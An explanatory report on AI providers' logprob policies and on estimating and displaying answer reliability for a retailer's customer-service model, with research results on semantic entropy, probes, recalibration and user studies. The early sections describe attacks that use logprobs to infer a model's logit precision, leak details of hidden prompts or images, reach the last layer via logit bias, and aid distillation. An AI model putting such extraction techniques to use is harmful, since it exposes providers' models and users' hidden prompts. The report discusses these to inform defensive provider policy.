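A more recent attack doesn't need logit bias. Computers store numbers in formats of different precision, and a provider can save memory and time by using a less precise one. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, showed that 20 logprobs from a single API call are enough to identify the format of the logits.

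A less precise format can store fewer different values, so its logits fall on a coarser grid. Suppose a model has only three tokens and stores logits in steps of one eighth, and the three logits are 5.25, 3.5 and 1.125. The softmax subtracts the same constant from each, here about 5.424, which gives logprobs of −0.174, −1.924 and −4.299. These no longer look like multiples of an eighth, but adding one number to all three puts them back on the grid. With three values this could be a coincidence. With 20, it is very unlikely unless the original logits were on that grid. (In real formats, the steps get larger as the numbers do.)

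Zhang and colleagues used this method to find that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16. Gemini 2.0 used 32 bits. A competitor who knew the format would learn something about how a company runs its model, but little that would help copy it. Rounding the logprobs or adding a little random noise would hide the grid, so this attack is a weak reason to withhold them completely.

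### Information from the prompt

Logprobs can also reveal information about the text or image a model has processed. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this at Apple with three open models that answer questions about images. They asked each model to say in one word whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to predict other details of the image from the logits of that word.

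The two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", mostly contained information that could change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. With larger sets of logits, the probes could also reliably predict the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned, and could predict the other objects in the image to some extent.

This kind of leak is a risk only when the person who sees the logprobs is not supposed to see the prompt. The retailer writes its own prompt, so it learns nothing secret from its provider's logprobs, but its customers might learn details of the prompt if the retailer passed the logprobs on to them. Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's outputs. The retailer should therefore keep raw logprobs on its own servers and show customers, at most, a score derived from them.

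A provider has more to hide when it adds its own instructions or conceals the model's reasoning. The probabilities of the final answer depend on everything the model wrote before it, so they might reveal part of a reasoning trace that the customer can't read, though none of these experiments tested this.

### Hidden reasoning

Returning logprobs for a model's reasoning would reveal the reasoning, because an API lists each logprob next to its token. According to O'Reilly's article, the large providers reportedly hide reasoning to prevent distillation and to let the model reason uncensored, which they consider useful for safety. A provider that encrypts the reasoning can't return its tokens with their probabilities.

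That doesn't explain why OpenAI also withholds logprobs for the visible answer when a model has reasoned. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer points out that none of OpenAI's reasoning models had returned logprobs since o1-preview, the first of them. The developer guesses that OpenAI had been calculating a separate, altered set of probabilities to hide information about special tokens, and then stopped. Nobody from OpenAI confirms this there.

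A simpler explanation is that OpenAI may have decided to offer fewer low-level controls in reasoning mode generally, and removed token confidence as a side effect. The rule in its guide that removes logprobs also removes temperature and top-p, which control how randomly the model picks tokens and have nothing to do with measuring confidence. Losing logprobs also matters less than it seems for reasoning models, because they often give their final tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

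### Cost, support and misreading

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers withhold complete probability distributions partly because of their size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per probability, each token of a reply would need about 400 kilobytes, and a reply of 200 tokens about 80 megabytes. But 20 logprobs per token take very little space, and a basic confidence score needs only the logprob of the token the model generated.

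Support may be a bigger cost, because customers who notice that logprobs vary between identical requests may report this as a fault. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a forum user describes OpenAI's logprobs as flaky and error-prone, and suspects that OpenAI would rather not expose how much its results vary. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, the logprobs of the next token did fluctuate around their averages. This happens mostly because the provider processes many customers' requests together and may send identical requests to different hardware.

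Google has also limited how often developers can request logprobs. *Get logprobs at output token level* describes a developer who received an error about a daily maximum after three calls. Google may have set such a limit because of cost, concern about distillation or both.

A provider might also withhold logprobs for fear that customers will misread them as the chance that an answer is true, but this is a poor reason. Customers can just as easily misread a percentage the model states, and no provider can stop them from asking for one. Providers' own advice also makes the mistake more likely. Dong calls logprobs a direct measure of the model's confidence and suggests accepting classifications above a threshold such as 90%, without first checking how often answers at that level are right. A warning and an example of recalibration would address the problem better than withholding logprobs.

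### What customers lose

Without logprobs, developers lose a confidence score that is especially useful for short answers and classification. O'Reilly's article calls withholding such features "a policy choice, not a technical limitation". It urges providers to return at least the top 20 logprobs for the whole output, including the reasoning, and warns that developers may move to open-weight models, which make logprobs available.

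Customers also lose a cheap way to detect when a provider updates a model, compresses it or changes its hidden instructions without telling anyone. The retailer's recalibration may no longer hold after such a change.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a test for such changes called logprob tracking. It sends the same short prompt repeatedly, asks for one token and averages the logprob of each possible token over two periods. The difference between the periods is

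$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the first and second periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens seen. The test checks whether $S$ is larger than ordinary fluctuation would produce by shuffling the replies between the two periods many times and recalculating $S$ each time. If the shuffled values are almost always smaller than the original $S$, the model has probably changed.

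The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a change as small as a single step of further training, but struggled with LoRA, a common training method that makes much smaller changes to the parameters. The table compares the method with two other tests. AUROC measures how well each test distinguished altered models from the originals, and the cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

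| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled text | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is cost.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little less than one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models. The researchers found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints, but two in four endpoints on Microsoft's Azure. The true number could be higher because, to avoid false alarms, they counted only values of $S$ above 1, which corresponds to token probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7 on average. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined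 to give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

Customers of an API without logprobs can still detect changes in the model, but it takes more work. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use short prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. A small change in the model can make one of those tokens appear much more often. Chauvin says in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that this method costs somewhat more than tracking logprobs and involves trying thousands of prompts to find suitable ones. The retailer could also grade a fresh sample of answers every month, which would reveal the changes that matter most to it, though more slowly.

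The leak that exposed a model's width could also have helped customers. Finlayson and colleagues note that the space of possible logits acts as a model's signature. If the logits change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also use the signature to catch a provider selling someone else's open model as its own. They concluded that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, but they mainly considered the harm from exposing a model's width and making its full outputs cheaper to obtain. They treated distillation as an existing threat.

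### Compromises

A provider doesn't have to choose between returning everything and returning nothing. It could combine several of the following limits.

| Limit | Benefit to the provider | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Return only the written token's logprob | Hides the alternatives, which are useful for distillation and reveal details of the prompt | No comparison between answer options |
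| Return the top 5 instead of the top 20 | Reveals less about the prompt and the precision of the logits | Too few options for some classification tasks |
| Round the figures | Hides numerical precision | Ties between very confident answers |
| Add random noise | Hides numerical precision and makes attacks on the last layer harder | Less reliable rankings |
| Forbid logit bias together with logprobs | Makes attacks on the last layer about ten times as expensive | Little, for confidence scores |
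| Cap daily requests or vet customers | Makes large-scale copying harder | Delays, paperwork or exclusion |

Preventing customers from using logit bias and logprobs together is the least disruptive restriction for a company that only wants a confidence score. OpenAI set a precedent in 2023 when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with a different setting. But an attacker could still target the model's last layer using logit bias alone, so a provider may also need to limit the number of requests with logit bias or replace logit bias with a simple list of forbidden tokens.

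Many answers from post-trained models have token probabilities close to 1, and rounding their logprobs can erase the differences between them. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 have logprobs of −0.0010 and −0.0001, which both become zero when rounded to two decimal places. A provider could avoid this by rounding the logarithm of the odds instead. The two values would then be 6.9 and 9.2, and rounding to one decimal place would preserve most of the ranking of answers by probability.

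Noise creates a similar problem. A random error of 0.01 in the logprob hardly affects an answer with a probability of 0.6, but it could reverse the order of the two very confident ones. Noise also offers limited protection if the provider draws new noise for every request, because anyone can repeat a request and average the results. Carlini and colleagues warn that adding enough noise to the logits to stop their attack could make the model less useful.

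A provider could return more information to customers it has vetted. According to O'Reilly's article, OpenAI already requires government identification before it supplies summaries of a model's reasoning, so a similar check for token probabilities seems feasible. Such a check would suit a large retailer better than a small shop or an independent researcher, and it would be hard to enforce against someone who uses many accounts.

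Chauvin argues that providers should return logprobs, especially for open-weight models and models behind the frontier, where theft isn't a threat. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and get the model's width, last layer and full probabilities from them. A host that withholds logprobs for such a model protects almost nothing except details of how it runs the model.

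Providers of closed frontier models should probably at least return the logprob of each token in the visible answer, without returning alternative tokens or allowing logit bias. The retailer could use these logprobs to calculate mean token probabilities and detect many changes to the model, while a competitor would learn much less than from the logprobs of the top 20 tokens at each position. A provider that considers even this too revealing could return a single reliability score for the whole answer.

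## Estimating reliability without access to token probabilities

A retailer that receives only text can still estimate how reliable an answer is. It can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, have a second model score the answer, or correct the model's stated confidence using graded answers to its own customers' questions. The provider could also return a score computed from the model's internal activations.

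### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

An answer that a model gives every time is more likely to be right than one that changes from request to request. For short answers, the retailer can estimate reliability from the share of replies that match the most common one. For longer answers, it needs a way to recognise replies that mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for this from earlier work in *Semantic Uncertainty*.

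The method samples several answers to a question and compares them in pairs, using a language model or a smaller classifier. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. The score is the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the answers in group $k$. If the retailer asks ten times how long a customer has to return a coat, and seven replies mean 30 days while three mean 14 days, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten replies meant 30 days, it would be 0, even if each was worded differently. Without grouping, those ten differently worded replies would have the highest possible entropy, 2.30.

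Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with ten answers per question on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. They used token probabilities to estimate the size of each group, but counting the answers in each group worked about as well, so the method needs only text. The models they tested, such as Llama 2, are now several generations old.

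The grouping can separate answers that differ only in how much detail they give. Asked when a television service launched, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. A retailer's replies would often differ in this way, for example when only some of them mention that the customer needs a receipt.

Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than a particular answer, which is one reason Tao and colleagues left it out of their comparison of 80 models. The retailer would get 0.61 whether it sent the customer "30 days" or "14 days". The share of samples that agree with the answer it sends would be 0.7 for "30 days" and 0.3 for "14 days".

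For long replies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But a reply with six claims and two questions per claim would need 36 extra answers, plus further requests to write the questions and compare the answers.

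Even for short answers, ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a more efficient way to estimate semantic entropy from a few samples. However, using fewer samples also makes the score coarser. Five answers can be split into groups with only seven combinations of sizes, so the score has at most seven values and the retailer has few thresholds to choose from. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that for AI agents, which work in many steps, the cost of resampling also grows with the number of steps.

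### Errors that the model repeats

Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If the model learned a retailer's old return period of 30 days, ten out of ten replies may give that figure, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look certain.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to each question from four open models and separated the errors that appeared in every sample from those that varied. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse, for errors the model repeated. A repeated error gets the best possible agreement score, so a right answer can at most tie with it, and right answers that vary a little score lower.

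Access to token probabilities would not have helped much. On the repeated errors, the answers' token probabilities had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.63. P(True) did somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.75.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this continues, sampling will catch a shrinking share of the mistakes in better models, because a larger proportion of those mistakes will be repeated errors.

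### Agreement combined with stated confidence

The retailer can get two kinds of evidence from the same requests by asking for a confidence figure with every sample. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only text. They tested four models on 500 questions from each of three sets of open questions. GPT-5-mini was the only closed commercial model among the four. The last column of the table gives its average, calculated from its results on the three sets.

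| Method | Answers generated | ECE, all models | AUROC, all models | AUROC, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated percentage | 1 | 0.235 | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| One stated distribution over several answers | 1 | 0.141 | 0.771 | 0.817 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.156 | 0.761 | 0.717 |
| Stated percentages, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.121 | 0.808 | 0.791 |
| Stated distributions, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.086 | 0.825 | 0.809 |

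Averaging stated confidence over five samples worked better than semantic entropy, which uses only the agreement between answers. SteerConf, a related method, had the highest average AUROC, 0.826. It checks whether the model's answers and stated confidence stay the same under prompts that encourage more or less caution.

For GPT-5-mini, a single request for a distribution did about as well as five requests and much better than semantic entropy. A retailer with a similar model should probably try the single request first. The evidence is limited, though, because in one of the three sets GPT-5-mini got only about 20 to 35 of the 500 questions wrong, so its AUROC there depends on few errors.

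Sampling can also make calibration worse when a model is usually right. On the same set, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was about 95%, and the ECE of its stated percentage rose from 0.010 with one request to 0.108 with five. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent replies pulled the average confidence too low.

Extra samples are especially expensive with reasoning models, because each one requires a new reasoning trace. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how many are worth buying. They used three open models and 17 sets of questions, and combined the two kinds of evidence with equal weight:

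$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of samples that agree}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average stated confidence in that answer})$$

If two replies give the answer "30 days", with confidences of 90% and 80%, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. If the second reply gives "14 days" instead, the method picks one of the two answers at random. The score for "30 days" would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

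| Score | Samples | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, science and technology | AUROC, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with both kinds of evidence beat eight samples with either kind alone, and the exact weights hardly mattered. The average gain in mathematics is probably overstated, because a set of only 60 competition problems makes up a third of the average. The AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.895 on that set, but by only 0.07 and 0.09 on the two larger sets. Results also varied by subject, and on law questions two samples with both kinds of evidence reached an AUROC of only 0.654.

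A retailer that uses a reasoning model can therefore get most of the benefit by asking each question twice. However, the model may repeat a wrong answer and state high confidence in it, so neither agreement between answers nor stated confidence reliably exposes such errors.

### A second model as the scorer

A different model may not make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues report that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

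The easiest way to use a second model is to send it the question and the answer and ask for a score, which takes one extra request. Sending them back to the same model adds little. Del and colleagues had reasoning models read their own finished traces and rate the answers in a separate pass. In mathematics, the best of three prompts had an AUROC of 0.738, hardly more than the 0.732 for a confidence percentage stated with the original answer.

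More elaborate methods don't necessarily help either. In one method in Wang and Zhang's comparison, five agents propose answers and five more discuss them. Its average AUROC was 0.787, lower than that of five averaged percentages. Wang and Zhang think that agents with a minority answer sometimes gave in to the majority even when it was wrong.

The retailer can also train a small model on answers its staff have graded. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of a question and answer whether the answer was right. They used about 2,000 graded answers for most datasets and tested the method on 12 open models, four sets of questions and four styles of prompt. They counted how often each method came first on four measures of calibration and discrimination. A version given several models'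 answers to each question came first 228 times, and token probabilities came first 107 times. Stated confidence, which was available with only one style of prompt, came first 9 times out of a possible 192.

A model like this runs on an ordinary computer and needs no extra requests to the provider if it scores a single model's answers. Grading is the main cost. At $2 an answer, grading 2,000 answers costs $4,000.

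A third option is to run an open model on the finished answer and train a probe on the open model's activations, which doesn't require access to the model that wrote the answer. Tan and colleagues tested this on science questions for which Qwen2.5-7B repeated its errors. A probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models that read Qwen's answers reached 0.81, and a probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874. If the retailer can run an open model and has graded answers for training, it could therefore get a score about as good as a probe on the original model's activations would give.

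A second model used to check answers will miss an error if it makes the same mistake as the first model or lacks the relevant facts. For example, if the retailer shortened its return period last month, a general-purpose model won't have the new period unless the current policy is in its prompt. If the retailer includes the policy, the second model can compare the answer with it and would catch this kind of repeated error.

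### Recalibration on the retailer's own cases

None of these scores is ready to use as a probability. The retailer can convert one with Platt scaling, the S-shaped correction that worked well on a small Llama model in Zhao and colleagues' tests. It fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to graded answers:

$$c' = \sigma(a\,c + b)$$

Here $c$ is the original score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The retailer draws a random sample of recent answers, has staff grade them, fits $a$ and $b$, and checks the result on graded answers it didn't use in the fit. This takes no extra requests to the model.

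The main weakness of verbalised confidence is that it cannot rank answers with the same stated confidence. Averaging the digits' probabilities would separate them but requires logprobs. Without logprobs, the retailer would have to ask the model twice or request a distribution.

Fitting two numbers takes few graded answers, but confirming that a threshold is safe takes more. Suppose the retailer wants to be 95% sure that at least 95% of the answers above its threshold are right. Grading 59 of them and finding no errors would be enough. But if their true accuracy is 97%, a sample of 59 has only about a 17% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 400 with 12 errors, the number expected at 97% accuracy, would also be enough.

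### A score from the provider

The provider can do something that the retailer can't. While the model writes an answer, it computes an activation vector $h$ at every token. A linear probe turns one of these vectors into a score:

$$c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

To set $w$ and $b$, the provider collects answers it knows to be right or wrong and fits the probe to their activations. It then recalibrates the score on other graded answers and returns one number with each reply. The model computes $h$ anyway, so the score requires almost no extra computation.

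Probes often work well on questions like the ones in their training data. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests before the model had written any of it. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length, but all 444 tasks came from one benchmark. Kumaran's results for Gemma 4 showed that probes don't always beat simpler scores.

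A provider's customers ask about everything from refunds to contracts, so the probe also has to work on questions unlike its training data. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions, using activations from before the model answered. It carried over to the other sets of questions except GSM8K's arithmetic problems, on which no method could predict success well.
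- In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes separated successful from failed reasoning states on 25 tasks. When applied to other tasks, they beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs, but the average AUROCs were only 0.67 and 0.71 for tasks of the same type, and 0.62 and 0.65 for tasks of different types.
- Tan and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated errors from the dataset they were trained on, and 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors from another dataset.

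*No Answer Needed* also compared the probe with classifiers that used only the text of the question. The text classifiers were slightly better on questions like their training data but much worse on other datasets. A retailer with thousands of graded answers may therefore gain little from a provider's probe as long as its customers keep asking the same kinds of questions. The probe would be more useful to a company that has few graded answers or whose customers start asking about something new.

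The best results on new tasks come from Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. CORAL works on multiple-choice questions. It runs the model once for each option and averages the activations over the option's tokens. A small neural network then predicts the error in the probability $p_j$ that the model gave to option $j$:

$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.3, the error is 0.7. CORAL adds its predicted errors to the original probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1, which can change the model's answer as well as its confidence.

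Miao and colleagues trained CORAL on two question datasets, one about common sense and one about reading comprehension, then tested it on four others without retraining. The table gives averages over three 7-billion-parameter models, calculated from the paper's results.

| New test | Accuracy: original → CORAL | ECE: original → CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 60% → 71% | 0.065 → 0.044 |
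| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78% → 82% | 0.303 → 0.083 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 49% → 64% | 0.154 → 0.098 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 47% → 49% | 0.128 → 0.043 |

Calibration improved on all four tests, but Miao and colleagues did not compare CORAL with temperature scaling, which might have achieved part of the reduction in ECE. They also did not measure AUROC, so it is unclear how much better the new probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Most importantly for the retailer, customers' questions come without answer options, and CORAL has not been tested on free-form replies. Linear probes did slightly better than networks with one to three hidden layers, and deeper networks did not help, so the neural network was not essential to CORAL.

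A provider would have to fit a new probe for each model, and the retailer would still have to check the score on its own questions.

### Whether one score would leak less

A single reliability score from a separate probe should reveal much less about a model than logprobs do. For a 200-token answer, the top 20 logprobs at each position come to 4,000 numbers. The attack that revealed the width of OpenAI's models needed large sets of logits from the unembedding. A single score doesn't provide those logits or show which other words the model was likely to produce. This inference is based on the amount of information returned, and an experiment would have to confirm it.

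A competitor could still use the score to help copy the model, by collecting many answers and training its own model on only those with high scores. If the provider also scored text that customers submitted, the competitor could have its own model's answers graded too. The provider could prevent this grading by scoring only answers that its model has just written.

Rounding the score would reduce the leak further but could make it less useful. If the score were rounded to the nearest five percentage points, the retailer could not tell 93% from 97%, and many companies need a threshold in that range. Finer steps near 100% would suit them better.

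### What a threshold saves or costs

Suppose the retailer pays $2 to have a person review an answer and loses $40 when a wrong answer reaches a customer. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, sending it without review costs $40(1-p)$ on average. This is less than $2 only if $p$ is above 0.95. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error.

The retailer has 10,000 answers, and 6,000 of them score above 95%. It reviews the other 4,000, which costs $8,000. The total depends on how many of the 6,000 are really right:

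| True accuracy of the 6,000 | Errors that reach customers | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 180 | $7,200 | $15,200 |
| 95% | 300 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| 80% | 1,200 | $48,000 | $56,000 |

Reviewing everything would cost $20,000, so a well-calibrated score saves $4,800, but an overconfident one can cost $36,000 more than having no score. The retailer should therefore review everything until it has tested the threshold on graded answers.

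Even when accuracy averages 97%, some of the answers may need review. Suppose 5,000 of the answers are 98.4% accurate and the other 1,000, which score just above the threshold, are 90% accurate. Reviewing those 1,000 would cost $2,000 and prevent 100 errors that would have cost $4,000, so the total cost would fall from $15,200 to $13,200. The retailer should check accuracy just above the threshold as well as the average.

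The retailer can use the same figures to decide when extra samples are worth buying. If a request costs one cent, one more sample for each of the 10,000 answers costs $100, as much as 50 reviews. The extra samples pay for themselves if they let the retailer safely skip more than 50 reviews, or if they catch three errors that would have reached customers.

### When to check the threshold again

A threshold that worked last month may no longer work today, even if the scores look the same. Providers don't always announce changes to a model, and the new version may be correct less often at the same score. The scores can also shift when the retailer rewrites its prompt, even if the answers stay the same.

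A change in what customers ask can have the same effect, even if the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose that, among answers above the threshold, 98% of those about deliveries and 85% of those about warranties are correct. If one in ten is about a warranty, overall accuracy is 96.7%. If a product recall raises that to four in ten, accuracy falls to 92.8% and the total cost rises to about $25,300, which is more than the cost of reviewing everything.

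Answers can also become wrong because the facts change. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 answers state the return period, and the retailer shortens it without updating the prompt. All 300 are now wrong. If the other 5,700 are still 97% accurate, the total cost rises from $15,200 to $26,840. The model's answers would still agree with one another, and its stated confidence would probably be as high as before, so neither score would reveal the problem.

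The retailer therefore needs to keep grading a random sample of the answers it sends without review. Grading 100 a week costs $200. At 97% accuracy, about three will be wrong. If the retailer investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks and notice a fall to 90% accuracy within a week almost nine times out of ten. A fall to 94% would usually take longer to notice, so the retailer should also add up the results over several weeks.

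## How people use a confidence score they are shown

The retailer can check its review threshold against a sample of graded answers, but a customer who reads "You have 30 days to return the coat. Confidence: 85%" sees only one answer and has no record of how often the retailer's 85% answers are right. The score helps this customer only if it changes what they do, for example by prompting them to check the returns page before throwing away the receipt. To use it this way, they have to understand the score, take it into account and have some way to check the answer.

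### What readers infer from an explanation

Without a score, people judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Each person saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

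Scores computed from the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.746 to 0.781. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.589 to 0.602. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

In further experiments, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. Readers trusted answers more when the wording was more confident, and "I am not sure" lowered their trust most. Trust also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

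The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to the model's token-based score, by keeping only the ratings where the wording and the score happened to agree. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where readers also had to choose an answer, their choices were no more accurate, because they did not know what to answer when they doubted the model. Across these experiments, readers agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

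### Hedging in the first person

In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft suggests first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". In the experiment behind this advice, 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of them. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

| Group | Final answers that agreed with the AI | Final answers that were right |
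|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "There is uncertainty, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. People without the AI did best, probably because they searched the web for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group whose AI did not hedge.

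The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. In the first-person group, people were right about as often when the AI's answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%). The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful in general, which helps when the AI is wrong half the time.

Hedging could do harm when the AI is usually right. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If the same effects held for a retailer whose AI's answers are 95% right, random hedges would lower customers' accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. A first-person hedge would help only on answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right, and an impersonal hedge only on those below about 57%. These limits are rough because they come from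 an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they show why the decision to hedge should be based on a good confidence score.

### Highlighting doubtful words

A display can also mark the parts of an answer that need checking. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* with 30 employees of a large technology company who could program in Python. Each corrected three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. One program had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694. The third had highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same code. The two kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text.

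| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

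One program added an unwanted zero to every result. The edit highlights marked that zero, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "if" and "return". Codex could have continued the code in several ways at those points, so a programmer who thought the highlights showed likely errors would be misled. In a reply from the retailer, probability highlights might colour the greeting and leave a wrong date unmarked. The edit highlights had an unusual advantage, however, because they came from people who had already found the errors.

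Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of displaying uncertainty with no display. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, and a third saw words coloured by token probability.

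Colouring the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram reduced the share of questions for which people clicked on links from 56% to 32%, and the share for which they searched the web from 34% to 25%. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere. None of the displays made people more accurate. People were right 65.7% of the time without a display and 61.7% to 64.8% of the time with one, which is not a statistically significant difference. With only 384 answers per group, the study could have missed a benefit of a few percentage points. The study also used ordinary confidence scores, which are often too high for wrong answers.

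### What "likely" and "85%" mean to a reader

Readers can take a score seriously and still misunderstand it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about possible confidence displays. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

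Confidence expressed in words is even easier to misunderstand. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase before it. They relied on it 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the 32-point gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is hard to dismiss because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

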